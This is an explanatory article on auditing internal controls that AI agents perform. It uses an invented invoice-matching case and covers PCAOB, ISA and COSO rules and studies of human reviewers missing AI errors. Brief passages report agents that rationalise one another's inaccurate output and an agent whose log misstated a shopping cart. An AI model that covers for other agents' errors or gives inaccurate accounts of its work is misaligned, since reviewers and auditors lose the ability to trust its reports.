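# When auditors can rely on controls that AI agents perform

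## What it means to rely on a control

In an audit of financial statements, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. Before a transaction reaches the accounts, it usually passes one or more controls, which are procedures meant to prevent errors or fraud or to detect them in time. The introductory *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* from the Center for Audit Quality, an American policy organisation for public company auditing, gives the example of a company that matches the delivery receipt with the vendor's invoice before it authorises payment. A company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the whole set of controls that keep its financial statements reliable.

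An auditor who relies on a control does less direct checking of the figures because tests have shown that the control works. For decades, auditors ran those tests on people who followed a procedure and programs that followed fixed logic. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and data to carry out multi-step tasks. Auditors therefore have to decide whether tests designed for people and fixed programs can show that an agent works.

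### Why auditors test controls

An auditor can always check figures directly. For amounts owed to suppliers, that means tracing recorded invoices to orders and delivery records, or writing to suppliers to ask what the company owes them. These checks, called substantive procedures, are slow and expensive at a company with a hundred thousand invoices a year. If the company's own matching has already caught the bad invoices, the auditor can check fewer of them directly.

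Textbooks write the trade-off as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises in the first place, control risk the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or catch it, and detection risk the chance that the auditor's own checks miss it too. Take an auditor who will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100%. Without reliance on controls, control risk is also 100%, so the auditor's checks may miss a material misstatement no more than 5% of the time. If tests support a control risk of 25%, the tolerable figure rises to 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25), and a much smaller sample will do. Suppose, though, that the tests misled the auditor and the control in fact stops nothing. The true audit risk is then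 20%, four times what the auditor meant to accept. (Firms mostly grade these risks in words, such as low and high, but the logic is the same.)

In the United States, the same tests can also support an opinion on whether ICFR was effective at year-end. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal control, the auditor designs tests of controls to support both that opinion and the assessment of control risk for the audit of the financial statements.

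These conclusions cover different periods. An opinion on ICFR concerns a single date, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before it, which may be less than the full year. To lower control risk, the auditor needs evidence for the entire period of reliance. Suppose a company moves its invoice matching from clerks to an agent on 1 September. For an opinion on ICFR at 31 December, the auditor can test the agent alone, provided four months is long enough to judge it. If the auditor also wants to check fewer invoices from the whole year, they need evidence that the clerks' matching worked from January to August.

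In the audit of the financial statements, an auditor who doubts a control can leave it untested, treat control risk as high and check more invoices. But for the ICFR opinion, the auditor must test every control that matters to the conclusion. The opinion must be adverse if there is even one material weakness, meaning a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected. This applies even when the figures turn out to be right.

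However good the controls are, the PCAOB requires auditors to do some substantive work on every relevant assertion. An assertion is a claim implicit in the accounts, for example that a recorded debt exists or that the list of debts is complete. Auditors also cannot conclude that a control works just because the figures contain no errors, since the suppliers may have sent correct invoices that year.

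Management has to reach its own conclusion on ICFR with its own evidence. The auditor obtains a written statement that management did not use the auditor's procedures as part of the basis for that conclusion. A company that hands a control to an agent therefore needs its own grounds for trusting it. If those grounds include an AI system's output, management is relying on that output, which is separate from any reliance by the auditor.

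### The standards and whom they bind

The American requirement comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals. Section 404(a) requires management to assess ICFR every year at companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment.

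The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains that section 404(b) applies to fewer companies than section 404(a). Section 404(b) generally applies to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. Companies with a float below $700 million and annual revenue below $100 million are exempt, as are most newly listed companies for up to five years if they stay within certain size limits.

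That group may soon shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the attestation requirement to companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of reporting. According to the SEC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), 80.8% of public companies would then be exempt. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that around 1,700 companies would be newly exempt. Their auditors would still audit the financial statements and could still rely on controls, but they would no longer have to test the operation of a control they did not want to rely on.

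AS 2201 binds the accounting firm, not the company. It applies when an auditor audits both ICFR and the financial statements. An amendment effective 15 December 2026 changes one paragraph on planning and adds another at the end, but does not change the rules on testing controls. Other PCAOB standards, including AS 2301 on responding to risk, cover audits of a public company's financial statements alone. Auditors of private American companies generally follow the standards of the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body.

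Most other countries work from the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 315 covers how the auditor identifies and assesses the risks of material misstatement, and ISA 330 covers how the auditor responds to them, including by testing controls. The ISAs bind an auditor only where national law or a national standard-setter adopts them. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), for example, issues its own version of ISA 315 as ASA 315. The AUASB staff bulletin *ASA 315 and the Auditor’s Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) describes the board's standards as legally enforceable for audits under the country's Corporations Act.

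An audit under the ISAs does not include a separate opinion on ICFR, so the only reason to test whether a control operates is to support the audit of the financial statements. According to the AUASB bulletin, the Australian text requires the auditor to evaluate the design of certain controls, such as those over journal entries and those that address significant risks, and to establish that the company has put them in place, whether or not the auditor intends to rely on them. When the auditor does intend to rely on controls, the auditor also tests how well they operate.

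### Design, operation and the four kinds of test

Auditors test both the design and the operation of a control, because either can fail. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if performed as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether someone or something able to perform the control did perform it as designed. Suppose a company wants to pay only for goods it has received, but its procedure compares the invoice with the order and never with the delivery record. The design is deficient because the company could pay for undelivered goods even if the clerk followed the procedure perfectly. If the procedure includes the delivery record but the clerk approves an invoice for 100 units when 80 arrived, the control has failed in operation.

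Under AS 2201, the auditor must also determine whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". For a clerk, the auditor can look at the job description, training and experience. An agent has system permissions and a record of past results, and the standard does not explain how to apply a condition about a person to an agent.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. The weakest is inquiry, in which the auditor asks the accounts-payable manager how the matching works and what happens to exceptions. Inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Observation, in which the auditor watches the matching take place, produces better evidence but covers only the occasions when the auditor is there. Inspection comes next and means examining documents the control leaves behind, such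 as approval records and the notes on flagged invoices. The strongest test is re-performance, in which the auditor takes an invoice the control has already handled, fetches the order and the delivery record, repeats the comparison and checks whether the result matches the control's.

In practice, auditors mix these tests. They often start with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the financial records, usually using some of each kind of test along the way. A walkthrough that includes inquiry, observation and inspection is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. It may not be enough to judge the control's operation, because auditors need more evidence when the risk attached to the control is higher. That risk depends on factors such as the size of the errors the control should stop, how often it runs, how much judgement it requires and how much it depends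 on other controls.

### Manual, automated and IT-dependent manual controls

Another of the PCAOB's risk factors is whether a person or a program performs the control. A person performs a manual control unaided, such as when a clerk compares a paper invoice with a signed delivery note. An automated application control runs entirely on fixed program logic. The AUASB bulletin's example is a "three-way match", in which an accounting package processes a transaction only if the purchase order, the shipping document and the invoice agree. An IT-dependent manual control falls between the two. In the bulletin's example, managers review a monthly payroll exception report for unusual or unauthorised changes, but their review is worth little if the system leaves changes off the report.

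Automated controls generally carry lower risk because a program follows the same steps every time. An auditor who has seen it handle a case correctly has good reason to expect the same result next time, so auditors may test such a control very lightly and in some circumstances carry last year's result forward. This holds only if nobody has tampered with the program or its data in the meantime, which IT general controls (ITGCs) exist to ensure. The table adapts examples from an appendix to ASA 315, the AUASB's *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement*, to a company that matches invoices by program.

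| Area | What could go wrong | Example of an ITGC |
|---|---|---|
| Program changes | A programmer loosens the matching rule without approval | Staff test and approve every change before it goes live |
| Access | A former employee can still log in and release payments | The company removes access promptly when someone leaves or changes jobs |
| Operations | The nightly matching run stops halfway | Staff monitor each run and correct processing errors |
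| Development | A new accounting system starts with incomplete order data | Management compares old and new data and approves the conversion |

ITGCs give the auditor reason to believe that the three-way match tested in June had not changed by November. They do not catch wrong invoices themselves. A login rule keeps unauthorised people out of the accounting system, but an authorised user can still enter the wrong amount. In an example from the AUASB bulletin, an auditor finds that a three-way match works, and so do the controls over changes to it. But nothing protects the database that holds the passwords of the people who can make those changes. The auditor may then be unable to rely on the match at all, unless some other procedure, such as checking the logs by hand, shows that nobody altered it.

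### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a company connects it to tools and data, so that it can look things up and act in other systems, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent that matches invoices might read a scanned invoice, look up the order in the purchasing system and the delivery record in the warehouse system, compare the three and write an approval into the accounting system. Agents are attractive for cases that fixed logic handles badly. For example, if an order lists "500 hex bolts M8" and the invoice bills five boxes of 100, a simple matching rule rejects the invoice, but a language model can work out that the two agree.

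The same flexibility makes the output less predictable. At each point, a model calculates probabilities for many possible continuations, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. The same input can therefore give different outputs on different runs, which is called nondeterminism. A small early difference can also change which record an agent looks up next, and therefore its final decision. The agent fits poorly into the usual classification because no person performs the match and no fixed rule determines its result.

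### The invoice case

The example from here on is an invented company with invented figures. Its accounts-payable agent compares each supplier invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt (the warehouse's record of what arrived). The agent approves invoices that match and flags the rest for staff.

The agent handles 120,000 invoices a year, or about 460 every working day. They average $5,000 each, for a total of $600 million. About 2% of them, or 2,400 a year, are defective and should be flagged because the price is higher than the order allows, the quantity is more than the warehouse received, or the goods never came. The agent can go wrong by flagging a sound invoice, which takes up staff time, or by approving a defective one, which can put an error into the accounts.

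Materiality for the audit, the size above which a misstatement matters, is $3 million. At the average invoice value, the 2,400 defective invoices have a face value of $12 million, but how much of that could be misstated depends on what is wrong with them. If each invoice overcharged by $500, an agent that missed all of them would let through $1.2 million in errors, well below materiality. If the invoices were for goods that never arrived, 600 wrong approvals would be enough to reach $3 million.

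## Deciding whether the company relies on the agent or on a person

Suppose the accounts-payable manager in the invoice case opens a list every afternoon of the roughly 460 invoices the agent handled that day, with a one-line reason for each decision, and releases the approved ones for payment. The company describes its control as "the manager reviews and approves matched invoices". If the manager looks only at the list, only the agent compares each invoice with its order and delivery record. An auditor who accepted the company's description would then test the manager, who had not made that comparison.

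Before planning any test, the auditor has to determine whether a person or the agent performs the control. That determines whether the auditor tests the person's work or gets evidence about the agent. An auditor who mistakes the agent's control for a person's can collect a year of signatures and assess control risk as low, even though nobody has tested whether the agent matches records correctly.

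### COSO's test of reliance

The most direct guidance on this choice is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five accounting, finance and internal audit associations. Companies most often evaluate ICFR using its 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which has five components and 17 principles.

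The guidance, which COSO released on 23 February 2026, explains how to apply those principles to generative AI. *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, stresses that the guidance is neither a new framework nor an update to the old one, and that it does not list every risk or control. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies not to treat the guidance as a "prescriptive rulebook". A company that departs from it does not have a deficient control for that reason alone.

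COSO sorts uses of AI by what the system does, because products and vendors change too quickly. It names eight capability types:

- extracting data
- transforming and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- coordinating workflows
- producing judgements and forecasts
- monitoring for anomalies
- retrieving and summarising knowledge
- working with people, for example through chat

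The invoice agent combines several of these. It extracts figures from a scan, converts five boxes of 100 bolts into 500 bolts, and matches the documents. Each step can fail separately. In one of COSO's examples, a tool misread the unfamiliar wording in a supplier's new contract template as "no discount". Testing the invoice agent only on clean, typed data would not expose that kind of error.

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output "as part of the evidence supporting an ICFR control's design or operating effectiveness". In COSO's example of reliance, the system matches journal entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI output alone. In its example without reliance, the system only suggests matches, and the control owner (the employee responsible for the control) re-performs the match on all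 or a sample of the items and documents the result. When management relies on the system, COSO expects the usual standard of ICFR evidence, including a record of the agent's configuration. The company may need less evidence if management does not rely on the system.

The manager with the afternoon list fits the example of reliance. The other example is harder to apply, because under it, re-performing "a sample" counts as non-reliance. If a control owner re-performs 300 matches out of 120,000, the company still depends on the agent for the other 119,700 invoices. The sample is only evidence of how well the agent works, so this looks like reliance under COSO's own definition.

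*Artificial Intelligence*, a note on IT audits by the accounting firm BDO, defines reliance as depending on the output "without sufficiently re-performing or independently validating the underlying activity", a condition that COSO's text lacks. BDO's wording deals better with samples because whether the company relies on the agent depends on how much the owner re-performed, but BDO does not explain how much is sufficient. An auditor can avoid arguing over what counts as reliance by asking what evidence, apart from the agent's output, shows that a given invoice was sound.

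### Finding the agents and their roles

The auditor can ask that question only about agents the company knows it has. COSO tells companies to list every active and planned use of generative AI and to search for "shadow AI", tools that staff adopted without approval. Each entry should give the tool's owner, objective, data sources, model and importance. COSO's sample entry is an invoice-extraction tool that belongs to accounts payable, reads suppliers' PDFs and runs on a third party's model. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* adds which decisions the tool influences and how people review its output, and these two items matter more to the auditor's choice.

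Such a list easily goes out of date. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that staff across a company can create agents on their own, and suggests keeping track of the software that lets them do so. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), written for the accounting firm Crowe, recommends including any tool that touches a reconciliation or closing the books, even if someone introduced it only to save time. It reports that external auditors often ask for the list and the reasons behind its risk rankings.

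For each agent on the list, the auditor then decides which of three roles it has.

| Role of the agent | In the invoice case | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | The agent enters invoice details in the accounting system, and a separate control compares them with the order and delivery record | The separate control |
| Performing a control | The agent compares the documents, and its approval releases the invoice | The agent |
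| Drafting for a person who performs the control | The agent proposes a match, and a clerk opens the order and delivery record and decides | The clerk's check and the records the clerk uses |

An agent's role depends on what happens after it produces its output, so one agent can have different roles for different invoices. Its role can also change without any change to the software. If clerks stop opening the delivery records in a busy December, an agent that used to draft for them now performs the control. The company's description of the process stays the same, and an auditor who watched the clerks in June would not know about the change.

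### Single agents and agentic workflows

Roles are harder to assign when several agents share a process. KPMG distinguishes an agent, which performs a discrete task, from an agentic workflow, in which a central "orchestrator" agent divides a larger goal among specialised agents and can change its approach as it works. In KPMG's examples, a single agent performs a three-way match on documents in several formats. In a workflow, the orchestrator assigns matching, discrepancy research and vendor messages to different agents, then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

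If an invoice lists 100 units but the warehouse received 80, a single agent would flag the mismatch and leave a clerk to resolve it. In a workflow with several agents, a research agent may first find a second delivery that seems to explain the gap, and another agent may get the supplier to confirm it. The clerk then receives the mismatch and the explanation together. KPMG warns that agents may rationalise one another's inaccurate output, or use it unchecked because validating it is not part of their task. If the clerk approves the explanation without opening the warehouse record, the research agent has in effect decided the case.

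The auditor therefore needs to assign a role at each step of the workflow and determine whether the steps follow a programmed sequence or the orchestrator chooses them. If the orchestrator chooses them, a walkthrough of one invoice shows only the path that invoice took.

### What makes a review a control

A company may say it doesn't need to rely on the agent because a person reviews the output. Whether that review counts as a control depends on its precision, meaning how small an error it would reliably catch. In its note on the COSO guidance, KPMG asks for a level of precision "commensurate with the risk".

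A precise review needs written criteria. For an invoice, the reviewer might check, as the agent does, whether the price is too high, the quantity is too large or goods are missing. "The invoice looks reasonable" is not a usable criterion, because two reviewers could disagree about the same invoice and an auditor could not repeat the check.

The review also needs a threshold for action that matches the size of the possible error. The agent handles about $2.3 million of invoices a day. The 600 wrong approvals a year that would reach materiality average just over two a day, worth about $11,500 a day. A manager who compares daily totals would have to notice a change of half a percent to catch them.

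Reviewers need information that does not come from the agent's own account of its work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes showing them the value the system read, its exact location on the document, and any rule the system used to convert it. Reviewers should also be able to open the original image and reject the system's reading. Someone checking an invoice also needs the warehouse's record, because even a perfect reading of the invoice does not show that the goods arrived.

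Finally, the reviewer needs enough time. A manager who spends an hour on the afternoon list has less than eight seconds for each invoice. Review takes longer when the agent writes poorly. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on audit tasks, the agents wrote in sentence fragments and formatted spreadsheet cells badly, which made their work harder to review.

A signature shows none of these things. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out about AI used in science, a record that holds only "accept" or "reject" cannot distinguish a real review from a rubber stamp. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* recommends recording the reviewer's action, time and reason, and counting four outcomes:

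- the reviewer corrects a machine error
- the reviewer accepts a machine error
- the reviewer needlessly changes a correct output
- the reviewer passes an unclear case to someone else

Accepted errors matter most here, and they do not appear in ordinary records. To count them, the company has to recheck some invoices or mix in some deliberately defective ones.

### How often people catch an agent's errors

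Researchers studied automation bias, or excessive trust in machines, long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which Skitka and colleagues found that people in a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the position of someone reviewing an agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they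 rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In one task, which resembled accounting, the agent had to reconcile a member's charges into a running total, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the defect in the hardest task.

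They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This does not prove that more time would have helped, because people who found a defect also had to fix it.

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and worked on short exercises, so the 39% is a poor guide to how many bad invoices a clerk would catch. The clerk's job is harder in one respect, because only 2% of the invoices are defective, whereas the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, counting the two with visible failures. People tend to miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the cases they were looking for when these made up 10% of the total. They were labelling cases rather than checking an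 AI's work, but a clerk reviewing invoices is also looking for rare cases.

Other experiments have found people missing many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, among accountants who use AI, junior staff are more likely than senior staff to accept AI output at face value, even when the system marks it as uncertain.

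Better displays may help people find errors faster without helping them find more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

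Reviewers may also rely too much on the agent if they see its answer first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people questions on which an AI model had low confidence, much as an agent passes doubtful invoices to a clerk. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who worked through smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same over-reliance. A company could therefore have clerks record their own comparison of the documents before they see the agent's explanation.

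None of these experiments measured accountants re-performing a match. A clerk with three documents open and clear criteria has an easier job than most of the participants did, and may do much better. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a review works just because a competent person did it, so the auditor needs evidence from the company's own reviewers.

### Reviewing every invoice or only the flagged ones

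The company could make people responsible for the whole control by having them re-perform every match. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to open the order and delivery record and compare them with the invoice. For 120,000 invoices a year, that takes 6,000 hours, or full-time work for three or four people. At ten minutes each, it takes 20,000 hours. The auditor would then have a manual control to test, but the company would lose much of the saving it wanted from the agent.

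Reviewing only the invoices that the agent flags takes far less time. Suppose the agent flags 90% of the defective invoices and, by mistake, 1% of the sound ones. Clerks then receive 2,160 defective invoices and 1,176 sound ones, about 13 a day. Even at ten minutes each, the reviews take 556 hours a year. The agent approves the other 116,664 invoices, and no one compares those with the order and delivery record. They include 240 defective invoices, which the clerks would miss even if they reviewed every flagged invoice perfectly.

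If all the defective invoices were for goods that never arrived, those 240 would put $1.2 million of errors into the accounts, which is below materiality. But the clerks will also make mistakes. If they wrongly release one in five of the defective invoices they receive, another 432 get through, bringing the total to 672 invoices, or $3.36 million.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under the American food-assistance programme, shows how much can depend on reviewing cases the AI does not flag. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the AI could not detect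 some types of error at all.

Supporters of risk-based review can reply that a control only has to be good enough for the risk, and that people should spend their time where errors are likely. COSO accepts this principle and asks for human involvement in proportion to the risk. Its examples of human review range from full re-performance to risk-based sampling of exceptions. In one example, a reconciliation agent posts a match by itself only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy, and everything else goes to a person.

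Some evidence suggests this can work. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated a system that accepts or rejects clear cases and sends ambiguous ones to people. Beyond a certain point, extra review brought little benefit. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) tested AI on sorting text into categories, and 87% of the errors fell in half of the items. Experts who checked 242 automatically accepted items overturned fewer than 5%. A 5% error rate would still be too high for invoices, because it would mean more than 5,800 errors among the agent's approvals, over twice the number of defective invoices the company receives.

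Whether checking an approved invoice is worth the time depends on what could be wrong with it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice and finds that checking pays only when the error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)

The formula expresses all costs in minutes. Assume that checking an approval takes three minutes, that a clerk costs $40 an hour, and that the cost of fixing an error is negligible. Paying $5,000 for goods that never arrived is equivalent to 7,500 minutes of a clerk's time, so checking every approval breaks even if 0.04% of them have this defect. For a $500 overcharge, the break-even rate is 0.4%. About 0.2% of the agent's approvals are defective (240 out of 116,664), so checking them all is worthwhile if the defects are mostly missing deliveries, but not if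 they are mostly overcharges.

Management can use this to judge what is economical, but the auditor has to judge whether a material error could get through. Both need to know the agent's true error rate, and underestimating it is risky. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, by telling it that the AI drafting a financial brief made errors at a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

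The company can't safely use confidence scores instead of measuring the error rate, because an agent can be confidently wrong, and those wrong approvals skip review. The company also needs to check a random sample of approved invoices, and a small sample may not be enough. If the agent had wrongly approved 600 invoices for missing goods, enough to reach materiality, a random sample of 300 approvals would have about a one in five chance of missing all of them.

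Risk-based review can therefore be enough, but only as part of a control that the agent largely performs. Elggren and colleagues similarly treat human review as the primary control when a person reviews each output before use, but they treat the automated process as part of the control's design when people step in only on exceptions. In the invoice case, clerks perform the control on the 3,336 flagged invoices, and the auditor can test their work as a manual control. The agent performs the control on the other 116,664, even though the manager signs the list every afternoon, so the auditor has to test the agent.

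## Whether the audit rules for automated controls fit an agent

In the invoice case, the agent alone compares 116,664 invoices a year with their orders and delivery records, so the auditor has to test the agent. The auditor can do much less testing if the rules for automated controls apply. Because a program does the same thing every time, those rules let the auditor test it once for each kind of transaction and, in later years, carry the result forward without repeating the test. An agent that can treat the same invoice differently on different runs may not qualify for either allowance.

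### One test for each kind of transaction

Suppose the company used an ordinary matching program instead of an agent. The program approves an invoice only if a delivery record exists, the price is no higher than on the order, and the quantity is no more than the warehouse received. An auditor can read those rules and test four invoices: a correct one, an overpriced one, one that bills too many units, and one for goods that never arrived. If the program approves the correct invoice and blocks the rest, the auditor has good reason to expect it to apply the same rules to the other 119,996.

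Auditors often call this a "test of one". The reasoning dates back to at least 2001, when the Journal of Accountancy described a standard from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) under which the "inherent consistency of IT processing" could let auditors test less. Similarly, under *ISA 330* from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), an auditor can expect an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses.

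AS 2201 can allow an auditor to test an automated control on a single case, although it has no rule about doing so. The PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough may provide enough evidence of a control's operation, depending on the risk. An automated control generally counts as lower risk if the relevant IT general controls work, so following one invoice of each kind through the system may be sufficient.

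The audit rules for automated controls work only if the same invoice gets the same result every time and all invoices of a kind pass through the same logic. Both assumptions can be false for an agent.

Because an agent's output can vary, one correct result doesn't show that the agent will always get an invoice right. Suppose the agent flags 90% of defective invoices and approves 99% of sound ones, and the auditor runs the four tests above. The agent will pass all four about 72% of the time, so the auditor would reject it more than a quarter of the time. An agent that flags only half of the defective invoices would still pass all four, and be accepted, about 12% of the time.

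A failed test of an agent is hard to interpret too. If an agent approves an overpriced invoice, this may be the one miss in ten that the company already expects, whereas a program that does so has a wrong rule and will approve the next invoice like it.

Companies can make repeated runs agree more often by turning down the randomness in a model's output, but an agent can still treat two invoices of the same kind differently. For example, one supplier might overcharge by raising the unit price and another by adding a line for "handling". A program that compares totals treats the two alike, but an agent's decision could also depend on each invoice's wording and layout. The auditor can list the program's kinds of transaction from the branches in its code. There is no such list for an agent, so nobody can say in advance how many kinds a "test of each" would have to cover.

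ISA 330 also requires evidence of how consistently the company applied a control during the year. A program's unchanged logic largely provides that evidence, but for an agent the auditor has to get it from many separate decisions.

### Carrying last year's result forward

Benchmarking saves even more work. An auditor who tested the matching program last year can skip the test this year if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The auditor must also verify that the program has not changed since the last test, called the baseline. AS 2201 offers this strategy only for automated application controls.

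The December 2026 amendment to AS 2201 affects only paragraphs .09 and .99, so the benchmarking rules in paragraphs B28 to B33 stay as they were. An agent has to meet the same conditions as any other automated control. Some software vendors mistakenly describe the benchmarking option as new. Kognitos' *AI Governance*, for example, refers to an "expanded benchmarking provision" in the amended standard.

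The PCAOB allows benchmarking because entirely automated controls generally do not break down through human failure. Human failure matters here because it is irregular. A clerk who handled an invoice correctly in March may get a similar one wrong in April. An agent can be inconsistent in the same way, even though on a literal reading it qualifies for benchmarking because it is not subject to human failures such as fatigue.

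The auditor then assesses how closely the control corresponds to a defined program within an application. The matching program corresponds exactly, because its code contains the matching rule. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools and data sources. The prompt may state the rule without determining how the model applies it. A company could treat the whole configuration as the program. The auditor could then confirm that the same configuration was still running, but could not tell from it how the agent handles an overpriced invoice.

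Benchmarking also suits applications that change little from period to period. A company can meet this condition by running its own copy of a model and freezing the prompt. The condition is harder to meet with a model that a vendor hosts and can update. Under AS 2201, benchmarking suits purchased software especially well when the vendor does not let customers change the source code. That makes sense if customers are the likely source of changes. But the vendor of a hosted model can replace it for all customers at once, even though they can't change the code themselves.

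Another factor is whether the company has a reliable report of compilation dates. Compiling a program turns the code programmers write into a form the computer can run. If the program was last compiled before the baseline test, this is evidence that nobody has changed it since the test. Nobody compiles a prompt, so the closest equivalent for an agent is a log with the version and change date of every part of its configuration. The company can keep such a log for its own prompt and thresholds, but for a hosted model it depends on what the vendor discloses.

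An automated control may also depend on files, tables, data and parameters. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If someone corrupts the table, the program gives wrong answers even though its code hasn't changed. An agent may depend on much more than one table, and KPMG lists memory as one of its basic components, along with the model and its tools. If a clerk tells the agent that one supplier's boxes always hold 100 bolts, and the agent stores this, it may treat that supplier's invoices differently from then on, even though nobody has edited the prompt or updated the model. If the agent stores corrections every day, the baseline may be out of date within a day.

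Even a suitable program needs a new baseline from time to time. The auditor decides when by considering the strength of the ITGCs, any changes to the program, other related tests, the consequences of errors, and changes in the business. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts, and so stops working when the company starts to post credits to the account. An auditor can find an assumption like this by reading the program's logic. With an agent, the auditor may discover it only when a new supplier sends an unfamiliar invoice and the agent misreads it.

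The most a company can do is run its own copy of the model, give the agent no memory, freeze the prompt and log every change. The auditor can then show that the agent has not changed, but this supports a weaker conclusion than it would for a program, because an unchanged program gives the same result on the same invoice, while an unchanged agent has, at best, the same error rate on the same mix of invoices. For example, an agent might miss 5% of defective typed invoices and 30% of defective handwritten ones. If a fifth of the defective invoices are handwritten, it misses 10% of them overall, or 240 out of 2,400. If the handwritten share doubles the following year, the same agent misses 15%, or 360. An auditor who relied on benchmarking would not test the agent that year and could easily overlook the increase.

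Even without benchmarking, AS 2201 lets the auditor use knowledge from past audits of any control, including earlier test results and any changes to the control, to assess its risk as lower and test it less. If a frozen agent does well in one year's tests, the auditor could reduce the next year's testing but should not drop it.

ISA 330 has a broader rule on evidence from earlier audits, which covers both manual and automated controls. The auditor must first establish whether the control has changed significantly since the last test. If a change makes the old evidence less relevant, the auditor tests the control again in the current audit. Otherwise, the auditor must test it at least once in every third audit and must test some controls in every audit. If the control addresses a significant risk, the auditor must test it in the current period.

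On that schedule, an auditor who tested the matching program in 2026 might next test it in 2029. ISA 330 allows this only after the auditor has considered several factors, such as whether the control is manual or automated, how good the ITGCs are, and what deviations earlier audits found. The auditor must also consider whether the lack of change in a control is a risk because circumstances have changed. This factor matters for a frozen agent, whose configuration may be the same as three years ago even though the company now has new suppliers and invoice templates and faces new kinds of fraud.

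### Testing the agent by the rules for people

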